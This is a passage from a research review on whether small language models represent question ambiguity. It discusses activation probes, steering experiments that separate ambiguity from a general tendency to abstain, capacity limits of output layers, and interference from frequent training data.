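The closest match to these controls on models under 5 billion parameters is in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026). Kazei studied how small models respond to factual questions they can't answer, mainly using Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. He used probes on the models' activations to predict, before a model produced a word, whether it would refuse or give a wrong answer.

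Kazei's 784 questions follow the logic of the four cells with a different cue. Models tend to fail on questions about events after their training data ends, so a probe for wrong answers could succeed just by detecting a recent year. Kazei therefore added 153 obscure questions about earlier events, such as who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. Qwen3-1.7B got two thirds of these wrong even though the answers were probably in its training data.

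The word-only controls were also stricter than usual. Besides TF-IDF, Kazei trained classifiers on features such as the question's year, length, subject area and intended difficulty. The measure of interest is how much the probe adds to the best of these controls.

At telling refusals from wrong answers, the probe beat the best control by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma. On Llama the margin was 2.2 points, which could be noise. All of Qwen's refusals were on questions about events after its cutoff, but the probe still beat the control by 9.6 points on those questions alone. So a model with under 2 billion parameters can have an internal signal that the wording of the question doesn't explain.

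Predicting whether an answer would be correct gave less consistent results, and one small model's result was a poor guide to another's. On Kazei's questions, Qwen's activations added about 2 points, which is within the noise. On PopQA and TriviaQA, two other collections of factual questions, they added 4 and 10 points, while Llama's added 25 and 21. When Kazei moved the correctness probes between datasets without retraining, Llama's kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common class, while Qwen's and Gemma's lost all of theirs.

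These results don't concern question regimes, because Kazei's labels describe what the model does with a question, not whether the question is ambiguous. The probe did detect something beyond the question's vocabulary, but this was largely the first word of the reply. When Kazei passed Qwen's refusal direction through the part of the network that chooses words, the ten highest-scoring results were all versions of "as", and Qwen's refusals nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff".

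An ambiguity probe on a late layer could detect that the model is about to begin a clarifying question with "Which", rather than detecting ambiguity itself. One way to avoid this is to test the probe only on questions that the model answers directly. These questions also matter most for deciding whether a model represents ambiguity without asking about it.

The best-controlled questions given to small models to study ambiguity are the minimal pairs that Itai and colleagues used with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They measured how far apart the two halves of the pairs were in Qwen3-4B's activations, relative to the spread within each half. This ratio peaked at 2.65 in the middle layers for harmful versus harmless requests and at 1.15 for invented versus real entities. It showed no notable rise for ambiguous versus clear questions.

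This fits the view that small models don't separate the regimes, but only weakly supports it. Most of the spread within each half comes from differences in topic, and removing one word from a question barely changes its topic. The ratio could therefore be low even if there is a small but consistent difference between the members of each pair. A probe trained to find that difference might still detect it.

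A successful probe on these pairs also would not settle whether the internal signal is more than vocabulary. Itai and colleagues made some questions ambiguous by deleting the qualifier, so its presence or absence remains a cue. In others, they replaced the topic with one that has several meanings. These questions are more useful because the qualifier can stay in place while the regime changes.

The main gap in the evidence is that no published study appears to have combined these controls to test ambiguous against clear questions on a model with fewer than 5 billion parameters. The experiment would need film-style questions in all four cells, on topics where the model has passed the knowledge check, and a second dataset whose clear questions don't rely on dates or places. With 200 questions from the unusual cells, a probe that was only guessing would score 50% on average, with a standard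 error of about 3.5 points, so even a score of 60% would be unlikely to occur by chance. The experiment would take little computing power, since Kazei ran all of the small-model experiments on one Apple computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

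## Whether the model uses the signal when it answers

Even if a probe passed every control for vocabulary, the model's later layers might still ignore the information that it reads.

### Information that later layers ignore

Later layers take in activations largely through weighted sums. Suppose that a set of weights $c$ decides between answering and asking for clarification, so that the model leans towards asking when $c \cdot x$ is high. Moving the activations $x$ a distance $m$ along a direction $\hat{r}$ changes this sum by

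$$c \cdot (x + m\hat{r}) - c \cdot x = m\,(c \cdot \hat{r})$$

If $\hat{r}$ is at right angles to $c$, the change is zero, even if a probe separates the questions well along $\hat{r}$. A real network is not linear and computes many such sums, so researchers can't look up $c$ and have to steer instead.

A probe can sometimes read information from activations that have no effect on the model's answer. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) describes a language model that had to infer how expert its conversation partner was. A probe could read the partner's expertise best at layer 8, but changing the activations there had no effect on the model's behaviour. The same change began to affect behaviour only near layer 36. This study covered one model and 28 base conversations, but *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the same mismatch, and its reverse, in networks that count objects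 in images. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the activations for the objects, but replacing those activations did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the prediction, although a probe could recover little about the count.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that researchers found the same for language by deleting the information that a probe relied on. How well a probe could read a property did not necessarily match how much the model's task depended on it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends removing or changing the information and checking whether later computations change as expected. This standard is demanding for ambiguity, because the model should start asking which film the user means, not just become less willing to answer.

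### Steering Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B

Itai and colleagues ran the most direct test on small models. They used a large language model, Kimi-K3, to rewrite clear AmbigQA questions as ambiguous ones, and kept the 1,199 minimal pairs of clear and ambiguous questions that passed automatic checks. They made a second set to test missing knowledge by replacing a real name in each question with an invented one.

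From 64 pairs of each set, they computed a steering direction at every layer. Each direction is the difference of mean activations at the last position of the question, scaled to length one. The two halves of a pair share a template, so the subtraction cancels much of what the halves have in common, such as being about a film's release date.

They then added the direction at one layer at a time, with a strength $m$ between −32 and 32 for Qwen3-4B. At ±32 some replies collapsed into repetition, so the main results use ±16. The test questions came from another 128 pairs per set. The model replied to each question three times, and another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention.

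In some of the middle layers, adding the ambiguity direction made Qwen3-4B abstain on more of the ambiguous questions, and subtracting it made the model abstain on fewer. The missing-knowledge direction did the same for questions about invented people and things. The effects varied across layers in nearly the same way whether or not Qwen3-4B reasoned in writing before it replied, with an average correlation of 0.94 for abstention rates. In both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, the effects grew as more of the direction was added or subtracted.

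Adding a direction also made the models abstain on questions they should have answered. This is consistent with the idea that the direction carries ambiguity, because a model ought to ask for clarification if it receives an internal signal that a clear question is ambiguous.

As a control, Itai and colleagues steered with random directions of the same length and saw no systematic change, so disturbing the activations by this amount isn't enough to produce the effect. The control came from a single run, and it leaves open whether another meaningful direction, such as one for a hesitant tone, would have worked as well as the ambiguity direction.

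They also computed directions from ambiguous and clear AmbigQA questions on different topics, and these unmatched directions had consistently smaller effects. Suppose an unmatched difference contains the useful part plus a difference in topic that is twice as long and at right angles to it. Once this direction is scaled to length one, a push of 16 along it moves the activations only $16/\sqrt{5} \approx 7$ units along the useful part. Kazei observed something similar in Qwen3-1.7B, where the plain difference of means picked up the topic and recency of the questions. However, the comparison somewhat favours the matched directions because the test pairs came from the same procedure.

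In one published example, Qwen3-4B was asked "When was the bill introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance?" and first answered 1940. With the ambiguity direction added, it reasoned that there were several pieces of legislation and asked the user to specify the bill. Itai and colleagues interpret this as a change in the model's recognition of uncertainty. The new reply is more fitting than "I don't know", but it doesn't name any of the bills. It's also unclear how typical this reply is, because the judge recorded only whether each reply abstained.

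### A few neurons in larger models

In earlier work on larger models, Zhang and colleagues tried to find the individual activations, or neurons, that carry the signal. They ranked the neurons by the size of their weights in probes for AmbigQA and SituatedQA, then added random noise to the top-ranked ones, which lowered the probes' accuracy. The crucial set was a single neuron in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Probes given only these neurons did nearly as well as probes given all of them, and transferred well between the two datasets.

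For the steering test, Zhang and colleagues selected 500 ambiguous questions per dataset, all of which the model had answered directly, so the abstention rate started at zero. They then steered either the few crucial neurons or all neurons. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model abstained after steering.

| Model | Crucial neurons | AmbigQA, crucial neurons only | AmbigQA, all neurons | SituatedQA, crucial neurons only | SituatedQA, all neurons |
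|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 18.0 | 68.8 | 23.8 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 52.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 | 93.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 13.2 | 53.6 | 11.6 | 56.8 |

The opposite push made the models answer 17% to 56% of the ambiguous questions on which they had abstained. Such a large effect from pushing only three neurons is strong evidence that the later layers do not ignore them. A comparison with randomly chosen neurons would strengthen the case, because the models had answered none of these questions before the push, so any change could only raise the rate.

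But in Mistral and Gemma, changing the one neuron that gave the probe most of its accuracy produced only a fifth to a third of the full steering effect. This must be partly because changing one neuron is a smaller change than changing thousands. The full steering direction probably also contains something besides ambiguity, because Zhang and colleagues built it by comparing ambiguous questions on which the model had abstained with clear questions it had answered. They also added a suffix to each question that reinforced that style of reply. The direction therefore reflects the difference between abstaining and answering as much as the difference between ambiguous and clear questions. Their judge accepted both requests for clarification and refusals for lack of information, so the percentages don't show which of the two the steering produced.

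### Choosing a direction by its effect

A direction can also be chosen by its effect on the model's replies. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) gave Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B questions paired with passages, and prompted them to reply "unanswerable" if the passage lacked the answer. They computed a difference of means at every layer and at several positions, added each candidate direction in turn, and kept the one that most raised the probability of "un", the first token of "unanswerable". To classify a new question, they measured how far its activations lay along the chosen direction.

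A classifier trained on activations did slightly better than the direction on the dataset it was trained on, finding about 87% of the unanswerable questions compared with about 83%. On datasets that neither had seen, the classifier's figure dropped by 30.2% on average and the direction's by 7.4%. Perhaps the classifier learned quirks of its dataset that don't affect the model's replies, and choosing the direction by its effect on those replies filtered them out. A simpler explanation is that the classifier overfit more easily because it had thousands of weights to fit, while the direction is a difference of means, with almost nothing to fit. However, the classifier transferred better to one of the four datasets, MuSiQue.

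The directions also carried over to the known-unknowns in SelfAware. After Lavi and colleagues adjusted the cutoff, F1 scores there were 71% to 79%. For questions that rest on a false assumption, they were only 59% to 62%.

When Lavi and colleagues added the direction at full strength, the models abstained on 96.8% of the unanswerable questions and 95.2% of the answerable ones, so whether the passage contained the answer no longer made much difference. When they subtracted it, the models still abstained on 19.4% of the unanswerable questions but only 2.0% of the answerable ones. The models were evidently still using some other signal that the answer was missing.

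None of these questions was ambiguous, so the study can't show that models use a signal of ambiguity. It does show that a direction can track a property of questions across datasets and also control the reply. But a direction chosen because it makes "unanswerable" more likely could easily promote abstention whatever the reason.

### Ambiguity or a general tendency to abstain

The same doubt applies to the ambiguity directions. Suppose that an ambiguous question adds a vector $a$ to the activations, and that being about to abstain, for whatever reason, adds a vector $b$. If the model abstains on a share $s$ of the ambiguous questions and a share $t$ of the clear ones, and topics cancel, the difference of means is

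$$r = a + (s - t)\,b$$

With $s = 0.3$ and $t = 0.1$, this is $a + 0.2b$. In Zhang and colleagues' contrast, the model abstained on all of one group and none of the other, which gives $a + b$. Pushing along either mixture would raise the abstention rate through $b$ even if the later layers did not use $a$.

The results for Qwen3-4B suggest that such a shared component exists. When asked who wrote the national anthem of Pineworth, an invented country, the model correctly replied that Pineworth isn't real. After Itai and colleagues subtracted the ambiguity direction, it named the novelist Stephen R. Donaldson. The question wasn't ambiguous, so subtracting a direction that encoded only ambiguity should not have changed the reply. Across the test set, intervening with the ambiguity direction also changed how often the model abstained on questions about invented things.

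The evidence in the other direction is weaker than it looks. AmbigQA's ambiguous questions include "Who is the editor of the *Canberra Times*?", which gives no date. Qwen3-4B declined to answer because it had no current data, and subtracting the missing-knowledge direction made it invent an editor. Since the model had declined for lack of knowledge, the direction may simply have worked as intended. The example also shows that the abstention rate on ambiguous questions includes replies that have nothing to do with ambiguity.

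At the layers where they worked best, the ambiguity and missing-knowledge directions had a cosine of 0.163. Random directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of about ±0.02, so the overlap is real, though small. A push of 16 along the ambiguity direction moves the activations about $16 \times 0.163 = 2.6$ units along the missing-knowledge direction, and Itai and colleagues report noticeable effects from small pushes in a series that started at 2. The overlap could therefore account for much of the effect. The ambiguity direction left refusals of harmful requests unchanged, so it can't control every kind of abstention.

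Larger models show more overlap. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven kinds of request, including incomplete ones and ones too indeterminate to answer. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Steering Gemma-2-9B along the direction for incomplete requests made it decline 92% of the prompts it should decline and 94% of those it should answer, up from 50% of each. The direction for indeterminate requests gave 96% and 93%. The researchers conclude that all the directions act as a single control over whether the model declines and differ mainly in how they make it decline.

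At these strengths, however, nearly every prompt drew a refusal, and any two directions will look alike when refusal rates are close to 100%. In Qwen-7B, the direction for incomplete requests left both rates at about 50%, so the control isn't equally strong in every direction. The wording of the replies is more informative. Steering along the direction for incomplete requests made the model briefly express confusion rather than ask for the missing detail.

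Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, measured the overlap between two other kinds of refusal. In models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the cosine between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79. They split each direction into a part along the line midway between the two, with a length of 0.92 to 0.95, and a remainder of 0.32 to 0.39. The first figure shows less overlap than it seems to, because two directions with nothing in common would each have 0.71 of their length along that line. Son and colleagues kept only questions that every model refused and whose matched versions every model answered. In the formula above, this sets $s - t$ to 1 and puts all of $b$ into both directions, which guarantees some overlap if $b$ exists at all.

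They describe refusal as happening in two steps, with the decision to decline coming first and later layers determining the reason. If clarification worked similarly, strengthening the shared part of the signal would produce abstentions, and only the specific part would determine whether the response was a question about which film the user meant.

### Steering judgements instead of replies

Restricting the model's answers to "Yes" or "No" is one way to keep abstention out of the test. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) did this in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, where they asked seven models, including the small Qwen3.5-4B and Phi-4-mini, whether a sentence was ambiguous. For example, "John and Anna are married" is ambiguous because they may be married to each other or to other people, while "John and Anna are married to each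 other" is clear. The difference of means over such pairs gave a direction for each of four types of ambiguity.

For a sentence $s$, they measured how far the model leaned towards "Yes":

$$\psi(s) = \log P(\text{Yes} \mid s) - \log P(\text{No} \mid s)$$

They then compared $\psi$ when adding the direction with $\psi$ when subtracting it, and called the direction selective if the gap was larger for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones. A direction that only made "Yes" more likely would shift $\psi$ equally for both kinds of sentence and have a selectivity of zero. The real directions were selective, mostly in the early to middle layers, but Nikas and colleagues themselves describe the effect as weak. Weak selectivity is hard to interpret, because even a perfect signal of ambiguity might push the model towards "Yes" by the same amount for both kinds of sentence.

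Their example of a steered reply is more informative. They asked the model when the current Dalai Lama was born, offered four years as options, and invited it to mention any ambiguity. Without steering, it replied that there was none. When they added the direction, it wrote that several people have held the title and described two candidates, the 14th Dalai Lama and an invented 15th, born in 1965. It still chose the right year, 1935, and lowered its confidence from 5 to 4 out of 5.

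A general tendency to abstain would not produce this reply, in which the model made up a second reading of a clear question. One would expect a misplaced signal of ambiguity to have this effect. But this is a single example, the prompt invited this kind of reply, and Nikas and colleagues caution that they may not have found a representation of ambiguity as such.

### An experiment that would separate the two

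The formula for the mixture suggests how to separate its parts. If researchers use only pairs in which the model answered both the ambiguous and the clear question directly, $s$ and $t$ are both zero and the difference of means is $a$ alone. Such pairs are easy to find, because models so rarely ask for clarification unprompted. Comparing ambiguous questions on which the model abstained with ambiguous questions that it answered gives an estimate of $b$. Any remaining overlap can then be subtracted:

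$$a' = a - (a \cdot \hat{b})\,\hat{b}$$

The two explanations predict different replies to the same steering vector, so the next step is to steer the model with $a'$, $\hat{b}$ and a random direction, all scaled to the same length, and score the content of the replies.

| Intervention | If the direction carries ambiguity | If it carries a tendency to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Add it to "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" | The model names two of the films or asks which one | The model replies that it can't answer |
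| Add it to "When did the film *Pulp Fiction* come out?" | The model looks for a second film and may invent one | The model replies that it can't answer |
| Subtract it from "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" | The model still replies that it knows no such book | The model invents an author |

The ambiguous questions should pass the knowledge check. Scorers should count a reply as naming the readings only if it gives real readings of that question. The same vector goes into every question, so it can't contain the dates of the *Casino Royale* films, and a model that lists them must have supplied them itself. Scorers should count a bare "Please specify" separately, because a model could produce it without finding a second reading.

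It would help to know how much a change in the style of the reply can do without any signal of ambiguity in the question. *AmbiSteer* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, computes its directions from two replies to the same question, one that acknowledges the ambiguity and one that commits to a single reading. Since the question is the same, such a direction mostly captures how the replies differ. If it worked as well as $a'$ on the *Casino Royale* question, the fact that the model names the readings would be weak evidence that $a'$ carries information about the question.

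Success in these tests would show that the direction can make a model look for other readings. It wouldn't show that the model relies on the direction when nobody is steering, since a strong push may work much like an added instruction to list alternatives. For that, researchers need questions on which the model does ask for clarification, perhaps because the prompt allows it. They can then give each ambiguous question the value that its clear version has along $\hat{a}'$, which is $a'$ scaled to length one, and leave everything else as it was:

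$$x'_{\text{amb}} = x_{\text{amb}} + \big[\hat{a}' \cdot (x_{\text{clear}} - x_{\text{amb}})\big]\,\hat{a}'$$

This keeps the change to a size that occurs naturally. If the model stops asking which *Casino Royale* the user means and gives one date, but still replies that it knows no novel called *Starlight Reverie*, it was using a signal of ambiguity. If it keeps asking, it may not use the signal, or it may have another way to produce the same reply.

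## Why limited capacity could keep a model from representing ambiguity

The probing and steering experiments don't explain why a small model should do worse than a large one. One possible reason is that it lacks capacity, which is how much a network can store and keep distinct given its parameters and the width of its layers. Another is that a small network has enough capacity in principle but keeps losing what it learns about ambiguity because training on more common material overwrites it.

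### The cost of storing several continuations

A language model's last step turns activations into a choice of word. Let $e$ be the list of $h$ activations at the end of the text so far, and let $d$ be the number of words in the vocabulary. The output layer is a table $W$ of $d \times h$ weights. It gives word $j$ the score $(We)_j$, and the scores become probabilities:

$$p(j) = \frac{e^{(We)_j}}{\sum_{l} e^{(We)_l}}$$

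Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, work out how many different pieces of text, or contexts, this layer can handle. In their simplified problem, each context has random activations scaled to length one, and $k$ randomly chosen words are equally likely to come next. They prove that the number of contexts the layer can store is proportional to

$$\frac{hd}{k}$$

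apart from logarithmic factors. The numerator is the number of weights in the layer, so a context with $k$ continuations takes up about $k$ times as much capacity as a context with one.

The reason is interference between contexts. Suppose the layer stores each context by adding a pattern to its weights that raises the scores of the $k$ right words by 1. Random activations overlap slightly, so when the layer reads one context, it also picks up a little of every other pattern. The overlap between two contexts has a variance of $1/h$, and a given word belongs to another context's list with probability $k/d$. With $n$ contexts, the interference on each word's score therefore has a variance of about

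$$n \times \frac{k}{d} \times \frac{1}{h} = \frac{nk}{hd}$$

The right words score only 1 higher than the others, so the layer makes mistakes once this variance gets too large. The limit is on the product $nk$, the total number of stored continuations. A layer that can store 12,000 contexts with one continuation each can store about 3,000 with four each, or a mixture such as 6,000 with one and 1,500 with four.

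Zucchet and colleagues use a counting argument to show that a cleverer choice of weights can't remove this need for capacity. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ words from the vocabulary, so $n$ contexts have $\binom{d}{k}^n$ possible answer keys. A layer with $hd$ weights can produce only a limited number of different keys. If there are far more possible keys than that, almost certainly no setting of the weights will produce a randomly chosen one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, it takes about 16 bits to specify one continuation and 58 bits to specify four, so the capacity needed again grows almost in proportion to $k$.

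Capacity also falls in trained layers, but less steeply. Zucchet and colleagues trained layers with 16,384 weights and counted a context as stored if the $k$ highest-scoring words were exactly the right ones. At 99% accuracy, the layers stored 1,028 contexts when $k$ was 4 and 385 when it was 16, so quadrupling $k$ reduced capacity by a factor of 2.7 rather than 4. Over the range they tested, capacity fell roughly as $k^{-0.77}$. The table applies both trends to the layer in the example.

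| Continuations per context | Contexts stored, by the theorem | Contexts stored, by the trend in trained layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| 16 | 750 | 1,400 |

The trained layers also stored 7 to 15 times as many contexts as the simple construction, so the construction is a better guide to the trend than to the number stored.

### How wide the layer has to be

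A layer could have many weights and still be too narrow. Zucchet and colleagues prove that the layer's width $h$ must be at least $2k$ for it to be able to give equal probability to any set of $k$ words and none to the rest, even if the rest of the network supplies the best possible activations.

A neat construction shows why $2k$ is enough. Give each word $j$ a different number $t_j$, and let its weights be $t_j, t_j^2, \dots, t_j^h$. The word's score is then a polynomial in $t_j$, and the activations are its coefficients. For a list $S$ of $k$ right words, choose the activations to match

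$$-\prod_{i \in S}(t - t_i)^2$$

which is zero for every word on the list and negative for every other word. Multiplying the activations by a large number then pushes the probability of the other words towards zero. The polynomial has degree $2k$, so it needs $2k$ activations. (Its constant term changes every score equally and has no effect on the probabilities.) With a narrower layer, some lists are always out of reach.

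This construction needs extremely precise activations. If the activations are slightly imprecise, a width proportional to $k\log(d/k)$ is enough, which is still roughly proportional to $k$.

Width is unlikely to be the problem for questions like the one about *Casino Royale*. In the ideal case, Qwen3-4B's 2,560 activations are enough for 1,280 equally likely continuations. Imprecision lowers that limit considerably, but a question with two or three readings should still be far below it.

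### Tests on whole language models

Zucchet and colleagues then tested a complete language model with 4 million parameters. They counted how often each word follows each pair of words in a collection of children's stories and generated training text from those counts, so they knew the true probabilities exactly. Because some continuations are much more likely than others, they measured ambiguity by the effective number of continuations, $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the true distribution. This equals $k$ when all $k$ continuations are equally likely. Among word pairs that were equally common in training, the model's probabilities were less accurate for pairs with more continuations.

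Making the model larger improved its accuracy by about the same proportion whether a word pair had few continuations or many. This fits the theorem, in which four continuations take up about four times as much capacity as one at every model size. The theorem alone therefore doesn't predict that small models will be especially weak on ambiguous contexts.

Zucchet and colleagues trained single layers on an equal mixture of contexts with 1 to 32 continuations. When there were too many contexts for a layer to store, it still learned those with few continuations, but its errors on those with many stayed high. A small model reaches its limit sooner than a large one, so it would start failing to learn ambiguous contexts sooner.

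Nobody knows the true probabilities for ordinary text, so Zucchet and colleagues used the predictions of the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, an open model, as a stand-in and compared the 1-billion-parameter version's predictions with them. Among contexts of similar frequency, the two models' predictions differed more when there were more plausible continuations. The correlation was as high as 0.61 but was weaker for contexts of medium frequency.

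The 7-billion-parameter version agreed with the 13-billion one more closely than the 1-billion version did, as expected, but its biggest gains were on common contexts with few continuations. If the extra parameters had mainly made room for ambiguous contexts, the gains should have been largest on those contexts. Perhaps both smaller models were still too small for the most ambiguous contexts, and the extra capacity went first to contexts that needed less of it. The 13-billion version, used as a stand-in, also makes errors, which could affect the comparison.

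The 4-million-parameter model systematically gave too much probability to words that could not come next. On a question about *Casino Royale*, the equivalent error would be to give some probability to dates that belong to neither film. A small model that confidently gives the 2006 date makes a different mistake, because it puts too much probability on one valid answer and too little on the other.

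### From the next word to the kind of question

Zucchet and colleagues use "ambiguity" more broadly than linguists do. In their sense, "the cat sat on the" is ambiguous because "mat", "floor" and "couch" could all come next, even though it isn't a question. A clear question can also have many continuations. A reply to "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" could begin with "It", "The", "In" or "November".

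An ambiguous question can have just one likely next word. Suppose developers train a model to reply "Which film do you mean?" whenever films share a title. After the undated *Casino Royale* question, the model should give nearly all the probability to "Which" as the next word. In the theorem's terms, $k$ is 1, and the context takes no more capacity to store than a clear question with a single answer.

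The counting argument suggests that flagging ambiguity takes little capacity. Specifying a list of four continuations takes about 58 bits, while a flag that a title is shared takes one. A network with no room for the release dates of several films could still have room for the flag. This comparison is only an inference from the theorem's proof, and it leaves out whatever the network needs to recognise the title and use the flag. But it does show that needing a lot of capacity to store answers doesn't imply needing a lot to represent the question regime.

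The theorem also assumes that the contexts have nothing in common, so the layer has to store each one separately, but real text has structure that a network can exploit. On some contexts that seemed to be rare in training, OLMo-2 1B agreed closely with the 13-billion-parameter model, and Zucchet and colleagues found that copying explained many of these cases. In 61% of them, the preceding word had already appeared in the passage, followed by the same next word, compared with 11% elsewhere. Similarly, a model that has stored facts about both *Casino Royale* films might infer that they share a title without having stored that separately.

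The theorem applies more directly to a model that responds by listing each reading with its answer. Such a model needs to store every answer, and if it lacks the capacity, it is missing knowledge, as in the view that ambiguity depends on what a model knows. The theorem doesn't show that small size is an obstacle for a model that only needs to notice the ambiguity and ask for clarification.

### How frequent tasks overwrite rare ones

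Training can erase a distinction even if it takes little capacity to represent. If two films share a title and people mention each equally often, a model needs three examples on average to see both. With three films, it needs 5.5 to see them all. Between those examples, it trains on much unrelated text, and each step adjusts the same parameters.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that this hurts small networks most. They began with simple networks that had to learn 32 tasks of very different frequency through a single layer of width $N$. Each task depends on several features, some more important than others. Huang and colleagues prove that the best network of width $N$ keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility:

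$$\text{utility} = \text{frequency of the task} \times \text{importance of the feature}$$

Suppose there are only two tasks. The common one makes up 99% of the examples, and its features have importance $1, \frac{1}{4}, \frac{1}{9}$ and so on. The rare one makes up 1% and has one feature of importance 1. The rare feature has a utility of 0.01, which falls between the common task's ninth feature, at $0.99/81 = 0.012$, and its tenth, at $0.99/100 = 0.0099$. It therefore ranks tenth, and only a network with a width of at least ten keeps it. A narrower network could represent the rare feature, but it reduces its average error more by using its width for finer details of the common task.

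More training doesn't help. Huang and colleagues trained some of their networks for a million steps, ten times the usual number, and the tasks that didn't fit at first still didn't fit.

The mechanism is easiest to see with a single neuron. Let $\theta$ measure how far the neuron has turned from the common task towards the rare one. After one rare example and then $G$ steps on the common task, what remains is approximately

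$$\theta_G \approx e^{-2\eta G}\,\theta_0$$

where $\theta_0$ is the value just after the rare example and $\eta$ is the size of each training step. With $\eta = 0.001$, the neuron keeps 82% of what it learned after 100 common steps but only 14% after 1,000. The next rare example then has to start almost from scratch. Huang and colleagues call this an update-and-forget loop. With a second neuron, each task can have its own.

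Wider networks can also accumulate what they learn from rare examples, because the common tasks eventually have little effect on the weights. A task changes the weights only to the extent that the network still gets it wrong, and a wide network has enough capacity to learn the common tasks almost completely.

### Varying the gap between rare examples

This explanation predicts that the spacing of rare examples affects learning even if their total number stays the same. Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplying all of the missed examples in one batch. The narrow networks learned something from each batch but lost nearly all of it before the next, while the wide ones kept enough for their learning to accumulate. Longer gaps did some harm at every width, but much more in narrow networks.

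The researchers then tested the idea on real language models, training OLMo models of about 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted two artificial tasks that the text was unlikely to contain already. In the comparison task, each of 100 random words has a hidden rank, and a third word shows whether the first ranks below the second. For example, "address analyze pony" means that "address" ranks below "analyze". The other task adds hidden numbers and keeps only the last two digits of the sum. Half of the possible pairs never appeared in training, so a model could do well on those only if it had learned the underlying order or arithmetic.

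The larger models learned much rarer tasks than the smaller ones did, and this was also true on the unseen pairs. Huang and colleagues also varied the spacing of the comparison examples, from one in every batch to 10 in every tenth batch and so on up to 100 in every hundredth. Short gaps made almost no difference, but the models learned the task less well with long ones. When 100 examples came every 100 batches, the larger models retained more of what they had learned from them than the smaller ones did.

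The training updates also matched the explanation's prediction. Huang and colleagues compared the direction in which ordinary text pushed certain neurons with the direction that would improve the comparison task. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the two were nearly perpendicular, so ordinary text barely interfered with the task. In the 20-million-parameter model, the cosine between them averaged 0.10 and varied a lot from batch to batch.

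This is good evidence that interference occurs in real language models, but not that it affects the small models people now use. The clearest case was in a model with 20 million parameters, a hundredth the size of many models that run on phones. Developers often train small models on an unusually large amount of text for their size, and Huang and colleagues did not test models trained this way. They present their account as one of several complementary explanations of why size helps.

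### More examples in place of more parameters

If a small model fails because a task is rare, making the task more common should help. In the two-task example, raising the rare task's share from 1% to 4% moves its feature from tenth place to fifth, so a network half as wide can keep it. But that network then has to drop the common task's fifth feature.

The OLMo models show something similar. With one comparison example per batch of about 4 million tokens, the smaller models stopped improving at the task one after another, while the larger ones kept improving. With ten or more per batch, models of all sizes improved at the task at about the same rate relative to their general language ability. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding examples of a task might be a more efficient way to teach it than using a larger model. But more examples were not enough for the smaller models in their addition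 task, where only the larger models learned the underlying rule, and only when examples were frequent.

This could explain why small models rarely ask for clarification only if clarifying questions are rare in training text. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Zucchet and colleagues measured how common they are. Counting them would be hard because examples of the same task can take many forms. Huang and colleagues got a lower bound for two ordinary tasks by searching the training text for set phrases such as "it has increased from". Searching for "which one do you mean" would give a similar bound for clarifying questions, but it would miss most other wordings.

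Clarifying questions may also be rare in training text even if noticing ambiguity often helps a model predict that text. For example, writers who mention the film *Casino Royale* often add the year because other films share the title, so a model that registers the shared title can predict the text better. In real text, one feature can serve many tasks, and its utility should reflect all of them. A small model could then keep a state that separates shared titles from unique ones but never learn to ask which film the user means. The view that models register ambiguity without acting on it predicts this outcome. If the state is useful for little besides asking, a small model might have neither the state nor the ability to ask.

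Huang and colleagues' method could test this directly. Researchers could invent film titles, give some one release date and others two, and insert these facts into the training text of small and large models. They would then add dialogues with clarifying questions only about the titles with two dates, vary how often these dialogues appear, and test the models on titles that never appeared in them. If small models learned to produce clarifying questions correctly once the dialogues were common enough, interference would be the more likely explanation. If they still failed, although they could recall both dates and a large model succeeded, small size would be an obstacle that more examples could not easily overcome. A probe for titles with two dates, with the usual controls for wording, would show whether the models that never produced clarifying questions still represented the ambiguity.

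## What comparisons across model sizes show

If small models fail to represent ambiguity because they lack capacity, a larger model trained on the same material should represent it better. More frequent requests for clarification wouldn't be enough to show this, because they could come from either a stronger internal signal of ambiguity or a lower threshold for acting on the same signal. Comparing activations can therefore lead to a different conclusion about the effect of size than comparing replies.

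Of the comparisons across model sizes, Kaide and Inoue's small study of block-stacking instructions is the closest to ambiguous questions. Qwen3-14B seemed to use the signal better than Qwen3-4B, although it didn't have much more of it. Other researchers have compared more sizes, but on tasks less similar to ambiguous questions.

### Probes for the framing of a prompt

*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking size effect. The researchers put one of two instructions before the same question, such as "Answer immediately. Give only the final answer." or "Take your time. Show all your reasoning." They then used a probe to predict, from the activations at the end of the prompt, which instruction the model had received. They also tested five contrasts besides effort: whether someone will score the answer,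 how capable the model supposedly is, how much is at stake, how expert the audience is, and whether to answer strictly or explore the topic. Each contrast had 200 pairs of prompts.

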